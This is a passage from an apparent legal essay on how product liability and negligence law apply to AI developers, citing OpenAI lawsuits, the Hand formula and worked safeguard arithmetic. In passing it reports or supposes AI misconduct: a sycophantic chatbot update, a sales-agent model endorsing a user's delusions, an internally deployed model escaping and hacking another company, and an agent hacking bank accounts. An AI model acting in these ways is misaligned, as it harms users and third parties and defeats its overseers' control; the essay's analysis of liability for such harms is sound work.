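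The split could matter to Winters because either Florida or California law may govern his recliner case. In Florida, Conway and at least one state trial judge have treated apps as products. If California law governs his design claims instead, OpenAI can cite the state ruling on social media platforms against him.

### The suits by state attorneys general

States have sued OpenAI too. Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026, in a complaint that describes ChatGPT as a dangerous product (Stan 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. Texas also sued that month, under its consumer protection laws (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

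*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reviews the eight complaints and finds that the main charge is that OpenAI deceived the public, particularly parents, with unfounded claims that ChatGPT was safe. The states also object to how the company collected children's data. A state can prove deception without proving that ChatGPT is a product or that a safer design existed, so private plaintiffs may learn little about design defects from the outcomes of these suits.

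### Harm from a model that nobody sold

Even if every court agreed that AI models are products, product liability would apply only to companies that sell or otherwise commercially distribute them. Ramakrishnan describes several ways a model could hurt people without being sold or commercially distributed.

If a developer guards its model's weights badly and a dishonest employee steals them and uses the model to kill people, product liability doesn't apply, because the developer has sold nothing. Negligence law does apply, because the general duty of care can include guarding against criminals. Courts sometimes excuse defendants from liability for other people's crimes, but they are less willing to do so when a thief takes something very dangerous and the harm was highly foreseeable. In 2008, for example, the Florida Supreme Court recognised a duty to guard anthrax against theft.

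Private test access raises a similar problem. A developer might decide that a model is too dangerous to release but give a copy to an outside tester without vetting the tester properly. If someone who works for the tester steals the model, the developer has again not distributed it commercially, but may well have been careless.

The developer might also use a model only for its own business. Ramakrishnan imagines one that works as a sales agent, chatting with people on message boards to interest them in the developer's other chatbots. It endorses one man's delusions about his brother, and the man attacks the brother. The brother has no product claim, because the developer never sold or distributed the sales agent.

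Open release is less clear-cut. A company that publishes its weights to help its other business may count as a commercial distributor, since the Restatement covers some products that companies give away for promotion. A developer with no commercial motive almost certainly doesn't count. Courts could drop the requirement of a commercial motive, but Ramakrishnan warns that a hobbyist who downloads a free model and builds a free app on it might then be liable for a defect that somebody else created.

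These gaps matter in a case Ramakrishnan reports, in which an internally deployed model escaped and hacked into another company. It is unclear from his description whether the developer was also selling that model. If it was not, the hacked company has no product claim. If it was, the hacked company could argue that the model was a defective product, but it would have to explain why that matters when the developer was running the copy that did the damage. Similarly, if a carmaker's test driver hits a pedestrian in a car the carmaker still owns, the pedestrian would ordinarily sue for negligent driving or testing, even if dealers are selling thousands of the same model. The hacked company's best claim is likewise that the developer failed to contain or watch its model properly.

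The October suits may let courts consider this kind of conduct. Bernard and Hendrix report that the attorneys general cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Iowa, unlike the other states, also brought a separate count over how OpenAI tested its autonomous agents.

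## Reasonable care under negligence law

People hurt by a model that nobody sold will usually have to sue in negligence, and people with a product claim tend to plead negligence as well. To succeed in negligence, they must show that the developer's conduct fell below the standard of care. Jurors get little guidance on where that standard lies. Under California's jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, a person is negligent if they do something "that a reasonably careful person would not do in the same situation" or fail to do something that such a person would do. The instruction doesn't mention cost, probability or industry practice, although the lawyers will argue about all of them.

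### The reasonable person

The standard of reasonable care is objective. Jurors compare what the defendant did with what an imaginary careful person would have done, so a developer that sincerely believed its model was safe may still have been negligent. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) applies this standard to people who build models. Whether they are hobbyists or paid experts, they have to know the techniques in common use. They don't have to adopt new research that isn't yet well established, so a developer that ignored DebugLM a month after its publication was probably not careless. The standard also depends on the job. A court might expect a modeller to have the equivalent of a doctorate in machine learning, but expect someone who cleans training data to know only what a high school or college graduate would.

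Defendants are held to common knowledge at a minimum, and a defendant that knows more has to act on it. Suppose two developers release chatbots that tell users to ignore chest pain equally often. One ran the usual tests and found nothing. The other ran an extra test, discovered the problem and released its chatbot anyway. The second developer is much easier to call careless, even though its chatbot is no more dangerous.

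OpenAI's knowledge grew in this way during 2025. After it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update and publicly explained what went wrong, it would have had a much weaker excuse for a similar failure. The episode may help Winters show what OpenAI knew by July, when he received his advice.

A developer's warnings about misuse also help show that the misuse was foreseeable. Ramakrishnan reports that in February 2025 OpenAI described its models as close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and that in June 2026 it said one model had reached that point. If a terrorist used that model to make a known pathogen, OpenAI could hardly call the misuse unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues think the industry's public warnings about misuse will generally count against it in this way.

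This gives developers a reason not to look for problems. Ramakrishnan points out that a company that tests thoroughly can cite its diligence, but it also compiles evidence that it knew of the danger, which may expose it to punitive damages (an extra award meant to punish). Negligence law partly corrects for this, because a jury can ask what a reasonable developer would have found. But the plaintiff then has to prove what the missing test would have shown.

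### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to define how much care is enough comes from a 1947 case about a barge. In January 1944 a tug's crew was adjusting mooring lines in New York harbour when a group of barges broke loose. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker. The tanker's propeller tore a hole in the barge, which sank with its cargo of flour. The man in charge of the barge had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help in time to save it.

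In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly at fault. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L, for loss), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner fails to take due care if:

B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He reasoned that the harbour was crowded with wartime traffic, so it was fair to require someone aboard during working hours. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) lists much the same factors for AI developers.

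To illustrate the formula, suppose a chatbot has 50 million users, each with a 1 in 100 million chance per year of dying because of its advice. A safeguard costing $4 million a year would remove 60 per cent of the risk, and the court values a death at $10 million.

expected deaths = 50 million × (1 ÷ 100 million) = 0.5 a year

expected loss = 0.5 × $10 million = $5 million a year

loss averted = 60% × $5 million = $3 million a year

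The safeguard costs $4 million and averts $3 million in expected harm, so the developer isn't negligent for leaving it out. The cost should be compared with $3 million rather than the full $5 million because the safeguard leaves 40 per cent of the risk in place.

With 100 million users, the same safeguard averts $6 million in losses, and the developer must adopt it under the formula. Each user adds 6 cents to the loss averted, so the safeguard becomes required at about 67 million users. This assumes that the safeguard costs the same however many people use the chatbot, as is roughly true of a change to the training data. If the developer has to pay human reviewers for every conversation, the cost rises in proportion to the benefit, and the larger developer can leave the safeguard out too.

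The formula is inexact because its result depends on how the court values a death and what it counts as a burden. If the court values a death at $14 million instead of $10 million, the safeguard averts $4.2 million in harm with 50 million users, and the smaller developer becomes negligent for omitting it. The burden also includes more than money. Ramakrishnan worries that a developer afraid of liability will make its model refuse useful questions, for instance about safe doses of a common medicine. Suppose the safeguard blocks a million good answers a year, worth $3 each to the people who wanted them. The burden rises to $7 million, and with a death valued at $10 million, even the developer with 100 million users no longer needs the safeguard.

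Hand conceded in a later case that these quantities are hard to measure, and judges seldom give juries the formula. Some judges have rejected part of it. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a British case about a cricket ball that hit a woman outside the ground, Lord Reid said he would weigh the chance and seriousness of an injury but not the difficulty of preventing it.

Meeting the standard may also cost a developer more than it saves if the developer could never pay for the harm in full. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets that must choose among three levels of safety for a model that could cause $200 billion of damage. The last column adds the cost of each level to the developer's expected loss, assuming that a catastrophe would force it to pay out everything it owns.

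| Safety level | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected damage | Developer's own expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The Hand formula requires the comprehensive level because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and averts another $800 million of damage. A purely selfish developer would choose the basic level. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law gives it a significant incentive to do better, because a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. On his figures, that works only if the court accepts the advanced level as reasonable. The developer then pays $50 million, less than the $60 million that negligence would cost it. If the court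 requires the comprehensive level, the developer saves money by being negligent.

### When nobody knows the probability

A real developer wouldn't know that the risk was 1 in 100 million and couldn't find out by testing. If it simulated a year's use by 10,000 people and none of them came to harm, it could conclude only that the risk was probably below about 3 in 10,000, which is 30,000 times higher.

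Suppose instead that the developer with 50 million users thinks the risk is either 1 in a billion or 1 in 10 million. The safeguard averts $300,000 a year if the lower figure is right and $30 million if the higher one is. If *q* is the probability that the higher figure is right, the safeguard is worth its $4 million when:

$0.3 million × (1 − *q*) + $30 million × *q* > $4 million

That is true if *q* is more than about one in eight. So even if the risk is probably tiny, a modest chance that it is large is enough to require the safeguard.

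If the developer puts *q* at 10 per cent, the safeguard isn't quite worth buying, but research into the risk is. A study that revealed the true risk would have a 10 per cent chance of leading the developer to spend $4 million to avert $30 million in harm, so it would be worth up to $2.6 million in the first year. A developer that refused to pay $500,000 for such a study would be careless, even though it had no duty yet to install the safeguard.

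*q* is a matter of opinion. After a death, the plaintiff's expert may put it at one in four and the developer's expert at one in fifty. The law requires jurors to judge by what the developer could have known beforehand, but they know that somebody died, which probably makes the higher figure seem more believable.

### *The T.J. Hooper* and industry custom

Jurors who can't determine the probabilities can ask what other developers do. Van der Merwe and colleagues say courts generally treat a departure from the industry's safety customs as strong evidence of negligence. Following those customs helps a defendant but doesn't guarantee a win.

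The classic authority is *The T.J. Hooper*, which Hand decided in 1932. Two tugs were towing coal barges in 1928 when two of the barges sank in a gale. Radio reports had forecast the storm, and other tugs had taken shelter, but neither of these tugs had a working receiver. The trial judge thought that coastal tugs almost universally carried one. Hand disagreed, finding that only one company supplied its tugs with receivers, but he still held the tugs' owners liable because a reliable receiver was cheap. Some precautions are so important, he wrote, that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) takes the case to mean that custom can't override reasonable practice. It adds that the decision depended on the cost of a receiver compared with the value of the lost cargo, which is close to the formula that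 Hand wrote down 15 years later.

Even if OpenAI proved that no developer was testing for sycophancy before release in April 2025, that alone wouldn't be a defense of the GPT-4o update. The jury would also consider whether a useful test was available and what it would have cost. Running a few hundred questions costs little compared with the possible harm from a chatbot as widely used as ChatGPT. OpenAI's best reply would be that the tug owners could buy a ready-made radio, whereas it would have had to invent a reliable test.

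The custom among leading developers is hard to identify, partly because there are so few of them. Ramakrishnan names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some practices seem common. Developers test new models for dangerous capabilities and train them to refuse certain requests, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have limited their most powerful models to selected users at first. But Ramakrishnan quotes the UK's AI Security Institute, which has found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. Developers also disagree on basic matters, such as whether to publish a model's weights and so give up the power to monitor or correct it.

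A practice shared by hundreds of tug companies probably reflects a lot of experience, but if there are only five developers, a practice that three of them share may reflect only three decisions. One company that drops a test can also change what is normal, and van der Merwe and colleagues fear that one developer's irresponsible practices could weaken its competitors' incentives to be careful. *The T.J. Hooper* helps because it lets a jury find that a whole industry's custom falls short of reasonable care. Plaintiffs may still struggle to prove what the custom is because, as Kierans and colleagues complain, developers disclose little about how they test models and manage risks. Published safety frameworks and technical standards can provide some of the missing evidence.

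### A malpractice standard for AI developers

Doctors are the main exception to the rule in *The T.J. Hooper*. In many states, a jury can't find a doctor negligent for following an accepted medical custom, even if the jurors think the custom is foolish. *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) considers whether people who build AI models should get similar treatment. Under the doctors' standard, called customary care, expert witnesses usually have to tell the jury what the custom is. A practitioner may follow a school of thought that most colleagues reject. Many states also require a member of the profession to certify that a claim has merit before a court will hear it. But professionals can't use a contract to escape liability for malpractice. Customary care also isn't necessarily a lower standard, since a profession may require more of its members than a jury would.

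Choi argues that an occupation should get this treatment when its science is too uncertain to replace judgement, when bad outcomes are therefore unavoidable, and when society needs the service anyway. A good surgeon will lose some patients, and without the rule jurors might blame the surgeon every time. AI work clearly produces unavoidable bad outcomes. Choi is less sure that it depends heavily on judgement, because modellers often reuse other people's algorithms and data and can measure errors more easily than ordinary programmers. In 2024, he also thought that AI wasn't yet an essential service.

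His support for a malpractice standard is therefore conditional. In *AI Malpractice* he favours strict liability for now. Once AI becomes part of ordinary life, he would apply customary care where experts can't agree and ordinary reasonable care where they can. His other essay is more favourable to a malpractice standard, and suggests that customary care may already suit AI better because practices are changing so fast. Ramakrishnan notes that Chinmayi Sharma's *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) also suggests a standard modelled on medicine.

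One objection is that AI developers have no settled professional norms for a court to apply. AI Frontiers argues that there is no consensus on the right standard or on who should set it. Choi himself quotes a U.S. government framework for managing AI risks on the "lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods". He replies that medicine had low prestige and quarrelling factions when courts first gave doctors this standard, and that courts need to defer to custom only when experts disagree.

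That answer works better for medicine, where a minority school usually has a fair number of members. With only five leading developers, one company's practices might count as a school, and each company would then set its own standard of care. Under the professional standard, the tug owners could have won by proving that respectable tug owners did without radios. The standard also suits some decisions poorly. Choosing a mixture of training data is a technical judgement on which competent modellers may differ, but OpenAI's decision to launch the GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease was partly a commercial one. Ordinary reasonable care, with custom as evidence, seems the better rule for such decisions.

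### The defence that nobody could have predicted the harm

A developer might admit that its model did something terrible but say that nobody could have predicted it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks that negligence law would sometimes have to accept this excuse. His argument, as Ramakrishnan presents it, goes roughly like this:

1. A defendant is negligent only if it failed to take some reasonable precaution.
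2. Some AI failures come from emergent behaviour that current science can't predict or prevent.
3. So no reasonable precaution was available against those failures, and the developer wasn't negligent.

Ramakrishnan replies that the developer could have chosen not to release the model. A developer may know that there is a substantial chance a model will do something harmful without knowing which harmful thing it will do. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth*, in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

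Weil's side can reasonably reply that courts rarely ask whether an activity was worth doing at all. A truck driver who takes a long, scenic route to the shop exposes more pedestrians to danger, but few judges would let a jury weigh the value of the scenery against the added risk. Ramakrishnan accepts this about the driver, but he thinks AI developers are different because social norms permit that sort of driving and don't permit a company to release a potentially dangerous AI system on the ground that the harm would be hard to predict.

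I think Ramakrishnan is right that unpredictability doesn't generally excuse a developer, but releasing a model with some unpredictable risk is careless only if the risk is unreasonably large. Ramakrishnan quotes Lord Reid's remark in *Bolton v. Stone* that people shouldn't play cricket on a ground where they can't avoid creating a substantial risk. The injured woman lost because players had hit a ball out of the ground only about six times in thirty years.

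The same is true of the hypothetical chatbot with 50 million users. If it is worth $1 a year to each of them, withdrawing it would cost $50 million to avert $5 million of expected loss. Releasing it is reasonable on those figures, although nobody can say which user will die. Suppose the model also has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing 10,000 people in some way nobody can specify. That adds 100 expected deaths, or $1 billion, and makes the release very hard to defend.

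The defence also depends on how precisely one describes the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a model that hacks into bank accounts after a user tells it to make money. The developer probably couldn't have foreseen that particular hack, but it could have foreseen that a model pursuing money might break the law. Choi says that the exact manner of the injury doesn't matter if the developer should have foreseen its general nature. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) argues that a developer shouldn't escape responsibility just because the causal path was new or obscure. Abungu wants courts to recognise a duty of care for whole categories of cases, and to consider the detailed facts when deciding whether the developer breached that duty and how far liability should extend.

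Describing the harm more broadly weakens the developer's position, but a description that covers any harm at all is too broad. Every developer can foresee that its model might somehow hurt somebody, so a test that required only that would exclude nothing. Developers could fairly say they had not foreseen emergent misalignment, for example, until researchers published the effect in 2025. Choi thinks the developer has a stronger argument when somebody else has retrained the model and it behaves very differently from the original.

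Developers don't seem eager to argue that a model's dangerous misbehaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer used that defence. Developers instead say that they took reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did in the Raine case. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer would expose itself to punitive damages if it admitted releasing a dangerous model because it couldn't reduce the risk.

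### Selbst's doubts about negligence

In *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, Selbst (2020) worries that more care may not prevent an AI system's errors. He focuses mainly on users. A doctor may rely on a diagnostic tool because it detects patterns no human can see, but then she can't tell its good recommendations from its bad ones, however careful she is. If no reasonable amount of care would have avoided the mistake, she isn't negligent, and her patient can't recover damages from her. Such tools could reduce the number of injuries while leaving more of the remaining victims without compensation.

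The argument is weaker when applied to developers. A doctor sees one recommendation at a time, but a developer can test the tool on many cases and count the errors. The developer can't predict which patients will get a wrong diagnosis, but can estimate how many will and decide whether that number is acceptable. The developer can therefore foresee these errors, which Selbst calls "statistical certainties". He points out that learned systems are harder to test than ordinary machines because engineers can rarely take them apart and check each piece. But he also notes that product liability law has handled drugs whose workings the makers didn't fully understand.

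Selbst's doubts about secrecy and speed apply fully to developers. Negligence law normally adapts to a new technology as courts learn what careful people do with it. Selbst fears that companies will hide too much, and change their systems too quickly, for that to happen. The Raines' case is still under way more than a year after they sued, and OpenAI has since released several newer models. A verdict on the care OpenAI took with GPT-4o may come too late for developers to learn much from it about the models they are then building.

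Selbst concludes that legislatures may have to require interpretable AI and more openness from the companies that make it. For claims against developers, openness matters more than interpretability. A jury doesn't need to understand a model's weights to judge the decision to release it, but it does need to know what the developer tested, what the results were and who decided they were good enough.

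## The risk-utility test and the safer alternative design

In a design defect claim, the jury compares the model with a better one that the developer could have released. Most courts use the risk-utility test for this comparison, under which a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. The best evidence of a defect is normally a safer design that would have kept most of the benefits. States disagree about which side has to prove what, which matters for learned systems because the developer holds most of the evidence.

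### Two versions of the test

Under section 2(b) of the Third Restatement, the plaintiff must prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Twerski and Henderson, who drafted this rule as the American Law Institute's Reporters, recall in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (2009) that they wanted to put Learned Hand's formula for negligence into plain words, with the alternative design as the precaution. But many judges were attached to calling this liability strict, and the two did not want to be remembered as "the guys who tried to kill strict products liability", so they kept the word "negligence" out of the rule.

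Twerski and Henderson count 25 states whose courts clearly support the rule. They argue that most of the others also require an alternative design in practice, whatever their courts call the test. They are defending their own work, and the count is from 2009, but they reviewed the decisions state by state. Proving that an alternative was feasible isn't enough under this approach. Jurors must also decide whether the alternative was reasonable and whether its absence made the product unsafe, according to a model jury charge from the New Jersey Courts.

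California's version comes from an accident in August 1970. Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader, which resembles a tall forklift, on a sloping building site in Santa Cruz. He was filling in for the regular operator and had little experience. When his load of lumber seemed to tip, other workers shouted at him to jump. He jumped, and a piece of falling lumber hit him. His expert testified that the loader should have had outriggers, arms that reach down to the ground to steady a machine. The maker's expert replied that outriggers would have turned the loader into a crane and that no competing loader of similar height had them. He conceded that one competitor offered them as an option on a taller model.

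In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (Tobriner, 1978), the California Supreme Court reversed a jury verdict for the maker because the trial judge had given the wrong instruction. The court held that a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its benefits don't outweigh its risks. Under the second test, the plaintiff has to prove only that the design caused the injury. The maker must then prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Tobriner put this burden on the maker because the feasibility and cost of other designs are technical matters that the maker knows best.

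That reason applies even more strongly to AI developers. Barker's expert could see that the loader had no outriggers, but an expert examining a chatbot can't see what the raters rewarded or which safeguards the developer tried and rejected.

### The factors in California's jury instruction

Californian jurors apply *Barker* through instruction 1204 in CACI, the state's standard set of civil jury instructions. Ramakrishnan quotes the 2026 text, which lists five factors and lets the judge add more. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, they would work roughly like this:

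- **The gravity of the potential harm.** A bad answer about chest pain can kill someone.
- **The likelihood of the harm.** This depends on how often the model gives bad answers and how often people act on them.
- **The feasibility of a safer design at the time of manufacture.** The plaintiff's side will usually offer a working example.
- **The cost of the alternative.** A filter that checks every answer uses computing power and slows the chatbot down.
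- **The disadvantages of the alternative.** The safer model may refuse good questions or answer them less helpfully.

The time of manufacture is unclear when a developer runs the model on its own computers and can replace it overnight. The date of the harmful conversation seems the best equivalent, since the developer was still choosing on that day which version to run. This makes the developer responsible for safeguards that became available after launch. It also fits the usual American rule, described by Twerski and Henderson, that sellers aren't liable for failing to act on knowledge nobody had at the time of sale.

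The instruction has no formula for combining the factors, so the lawyers argue over all of them. Peters (2013) explains in *Products-liability jury instructions* that the test lets in evidence about past failures, the record of safe use and the cost of changing the product. Trials therefore need more experts and take longer. Peters represents plaintiffs, who generally prefer the simpler consumer expectations test, and he complains that risk-utility pushes jurors towards thinking about negligence.

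California still treats the maker's care and the design's safety as separate questions. Tobriner wrote that a maker who took every reasonable precaution can still be liable if the jury concludes, with hindsight, that the design was unsafe.

### Alternative designs for a model

A plaintiff suing over a learned system can propose several kinds of alternative design, mostly by reversing one of the developer's choices. Some of these designs are easier for an outsider to test than others.

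| Alternative | How an expert could test it | What only the developer has |
|---|---|---|
| Different training data or rewards | Retrain with only that change, then give both versions the same conversations | The data, the training code and the model as it was before the change |
| An added filter or different standing instructions | Run the same conversations with and without it | The existing safeguards and the exact version the plaintiff used |
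| Narrower permitted uses | Count the harmful conversations that the limit would have prevented | Usage logs |
| An earlier version | Give both versions the same conversations | The old weights, if the public can no longer use that version |
| A rival's model | Give both models the same conversations | The version of its own model that the plaintiff used |
| No release | Compare all the model's benefits with all its harms | Full records of use and of reported injuries |

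Retraining is the most direct way to test a complaint about data or rewards, but it is expensive. The expert should also do it several times, because two training runs can produce somewhat different models by chance. Without access to the developer's materials, the expert could make the same change to an openly available model. The developer would then argue, often with some justification, that the result is weak evidence about its own much larger system.

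A filter is much easier to test. An outside expert can build one and put it between a public model and a set of simulated users. Different standing instructions are nearly as easy to test. In Ramakrishnan's example, the model's existing instructions were to put great weight on pleasing users, so the plaintiff could propose instructions that didn't. The expert still needs the developer's help to show that the test reproduces what the plaintiff saw, because the public model may have changed several times before trial.

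Limits on use are a familiar kind of alternative design. Plaintiffs have argued, for example, that Tesla should have kept drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads. A chatbot developer could block questions about drug doses or refuse accounts to children. The expert could use the logs to count how many harmful conversations fell into the blocked category, but would need other evidence to estimate how many users would lie about their age.

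An earlier version of a system is convincing as a safer alternative design because it clearly existed, like the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored. The developer can only argue about what users would lose by going back to it.

A rival's safer model proves that greater safety is achievable, though it may not show how. The developer can also reply, as the loader's maker did about outriggers, that the rival sells a different kind of machine. A cautious medical chatbot is weak evidence that a chatbot for writing fiction could have been as cautious. But if two general-purpose assistants are about equally useful and one gives a quarter as many harmful answers, the developer of the worse one would struggle to justify the difference.

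The last alternative, releasing nothing, mostly fails under this test. Twerski and Henderson distinguish whether a maker could have sold a safer version of a product from whether anyone should sell that sort of product at all. They call liability on the second ground "category liability" and say American courts have never imposed it. Beer would be safer without alcohol, but useless to the people who want beer. A New York court likewise rejected a claim that cigarette makers should have sold only "light" cigarettes, because smokers didn't regard them as a substitute for regular ones.

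The Restatement's comments allow a narrow exception to the safer-alternative requirement for products that are extremely dangerous and have very little social value. Twerski and Henderson admit that they added it under pressure, and they found no court that had used it in the following ten years. The exception probably wouldn't cover a general-purpose chatbot with millions of satisfied users, but it might cover a model used mainly to design pathogens.

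Declining to release an update is different, because the developer would have kept the previous version running, and that version is an ordinary alternative design. A plaintiff who argues that nobody should have released any such model will usually do better in negligence, where Ramakrishnan thinks the decision to release can itself be careless.

### Weighing a safeguard

Suppose a plaintiff's expert tests a health chatbot on 10,000 conversations with simulated users who are at risk of serious harm, and doctors judge 40 of its replies harmful. The expert then adds a safeguard that checks each reply before the user sees it, and runs another 10,000 conversations of the same kind. This time there are 10 harmful replies. The difference is 30, but some of it could be luck. For rare events like these, the expert can estimate the margin of error from the two counts:

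standard error ≈ √(40 + 10) ≈ 7.1

95% interval ≈ 30 ± (1.96 × 7.1) ≈ 16 to 44

Even the low end of the interval is well above zero, so the safeguard almost certainly works on conversations like these. The interval doesn't account for the risk that simulated users behave differently from real ones. The developer's expert will no doubt raise this limitation.

The safeguard also has a disadvantage. It raises the rate at which the chatbot wrongly refuses harmless health questions from 1 per cent to 3 per cent. The jury can't compare that with 30 harmful replies until it knows how many harmless questions people ask. Suppose the logs show 200,000 of them for every 10,000 at-risk conversations:

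extra refusals = 200,000 × (3% − 1%) = 4,000

refusals per harmful reply prevented = 4,000 ÷ 30 ≈ 133

Using the ends of the interval instead of the middle, the figure could be anywhere from about 90 to 250.

Whether 133 refusals are too many depends on how they affect people. Assume that one harmful reply in 100 leads to a death, which the court values at $10 million, and that running the safeguard costs $50,000. Preventing 30 harmful replies is then worth $3 million. If each refusal wastes only a few minutes, worth perhaps $5, the 4,000 refusals cost $20,000. The safeguard's total cost is then $70,000, far less than its benefit.

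But a woman who asks about a symptom and gets no answer may not realise that she should see a doctor. If one refusal in 10,000 leads to a death, the refusals cost $4 million and the safeguard does more harm than good. The break-even point is about one death in 13,600 refusals, and the expert's test doesn't show whether the actual rate is higher or lower.

The burden of proof could settle such a case. Suppose the jurors believe everything the expert said about the 30 harmful replies but can't decide whether the refusals are worse. In a state that follows the Restatement, the plaintiff loses because she hasn't proved that her alternative was reasonable. In California, the developer loses because it hasn't proved that the benefits of its design outweigh the risks. California's rule seems better suited to this problem, because the developer can survey users whom its chatbot refused and the plaintiff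 can't. The rule also gives developers a reason to collect such evidence before anyone sues, although some of it may help the plaintiff.

The plaintiff can also propose a better safeguard. Suppose a milder version answers doubtful questions but adds advice to see a doctor. It leaves 15 harmful replies and raises wrongful refusals only to 1.2 per cent:

| | No safeguard | Mild safeguard | Strict safeguard |
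|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies in 10,000 at-risk conversations | 40 | 15 | 10 |
| Wrongful refusals of 200,000 harmless questions | 2,000 | 2,400 | 6,000 |
| Extra refusals per harmful reply prevented | – | 16 | 133 |

If the mild safeguard also costs $50,000 to run, it is worth having unless more than about one refusal in 1,600 leads to a death. The strict safeguard causes 3,600 more refusals than the mild one and prevents only five more harmful replies, few enough that the difference could easily be luck. A jury could reasonably reject the strict safeguard and still find the chatbot defective because it lacked the mild one, so the developer can't win just by showing that the plaintiff's first proposal was flawed.

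Jurors probably wouldn't calculate any of this. The plaintiff's lawyer would read out the worst of the 40 replies, and the developer's lawyer would call a doctor to describe patients who sought help too late. The experts can still use the arithmetic to find which missing number matters most.

### Fixes that cause other injuries

Developers often object that retraining a model to remove one error can create others. Courts have dealt with the same objection about cars. Tobriner discusses *Self v. General Motors*, in which a passenger complained about the position of a fuel tank that exploded in a crash. A different position might have prevented the explosion but increased the risk of injury in more common kinds of crash, and the court held that this was relevant. Ford and Mazda made a similar argument in an Illinois case described by Twerski and Henderson. A drunk driver had hit James Mikolajczyk's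 Ford Escort from behind, and his seat gave way, throwing him backwards. The companies presented evidence that a seat that yields may be safer for other drivers in other crashes, and may even have protected the passenger behind Mikolajczyk.

The objection is stronger for models, because retraining changes many weights at once and nobody can tell what else has changed by inspecting the result. But whether it holds in a given case is still a question of fact. For example, retraining Tülu 3 on fewer misleading examples reduced its false denials without making it gullible. An expert who proposes a retrained model should run the developer's full set of release tests on it and also test it on conversations like the plaintiff's. A developer that won't supply its release tests has little basis for objecting that the expert didn't run them.

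Hindsight creates a further problem. After a death, an expert can easily write a filter that catches the fatal conversation. Even an honest expert may try many filters and report the one that did best. If 20 useless filters each have a 2.5 per cent chance of looking clearly helpful by luck, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%

The remedy is to test the chosen filter on conversations that the expert didn't use to build or select it. A judge could reasonably give little weight to an alternative that had never passed such a test.

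Better statistics won't entirely remove the bias, because the jury meets the person the old design hurt but not the people the new one would hurt. One jury might fault a chatbot for answering a question about chest pain badly, and another might fault its successor for refusing to answer. Both verdicts could be right if a third design would have avoided both injuries, but if no such design existed, at least one jury demanded something impossible.

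### Benefits and harms to strangers

Some of the people affected by a model never use it. A father asks a chatbot about his daughter's fever, and she benefits if the answer is good. Neither the developer's revenue nor the father's satisfaction measures her benefit very well. Tobriner's list of factors includes the alternative's adverse consequences "to the product and to the consumer", but the daughter isn't obviously a consumer.

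Ramakrishnan is more worried about strangers whom users harm. Training an image model to refuse to make pornography protects people who never agreed to appear in it, but frustrates customers whose requests are lawful. Training an openly released model not to help anyone cause a pandemic would make it less useful to honest biologists. In both cases the safeguard restricts users, while much of the benefit goes to strangers. Ramakrishnan fears that product liability, which developed to protect consumers, will lead courts to undervalue such safeguards. Developers may already favour their customers for commercial reasons.

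This is a better objection to the consumer expectations test than to risk-utility. California's instruction does not restrict the "potential harm" to harm suffered by users, and Tobriner expressly included bystanders among the people whom an unsafe design may injure. The judge can add benefits to strangers as another relevant factor. But in Mikolajczyk's case the Illinois Supreme Court made consumer expectations one factor within risk-utility, so a developer there could argue that its customers expected an unrestricted model. A judge should tell the jury that customers' expectations do not excuse an injury to a stranger.

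Benefits to people outside the lawsuit are difficult to count under any test, including negligence. Medical records document a plaintiff's injury, but the system's logs don't show that a user's daughter recovered from a fever.

### Product versus process

Ramakrishnan's broader objection, that the design question draws jurors away from how the developer made, tested and supervised its model, is clearest when software and people share the work. Suppose a developer has software that flags suspicious conversations and employees who review them. The software flags 90 per cent of the users who are planning attacks, but the employees have time to read only half of the flagged conversations:

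share of dangerous users caught = 90% × 50% = 45%

A jury looking for a defect in the software may find none, since 90 per cent is quite good. The developer's failure was hiring too few people, and it would be odd to call a larger staff an "alternative design". In negligence, the jury can consider the flags and the staffing together and decide whether the developer took reasonable care overall.

The boundary is harder to draw if a second model does the reviewing. Ramakrishnan imagines a monitor that runs on separate machines, watches all of the developer's models and never sends anything back to them. The developer hasn't sold the monitor, so it may not be part of any product. If the monitor misses a cyberattack, the victim's right to sue in product liability could depend on how the developer connected its systems, even though that has nothing to do with how careful the developer was or how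 much danger it created.

Sharkey, a leading defender of the product approach, argues in *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024) that a developer's choices, from cleaning the training data to testing the model, can all support a product claim. Ramakrishnan agrees, but thinks the design question will distort how much weight jurors give those choices.

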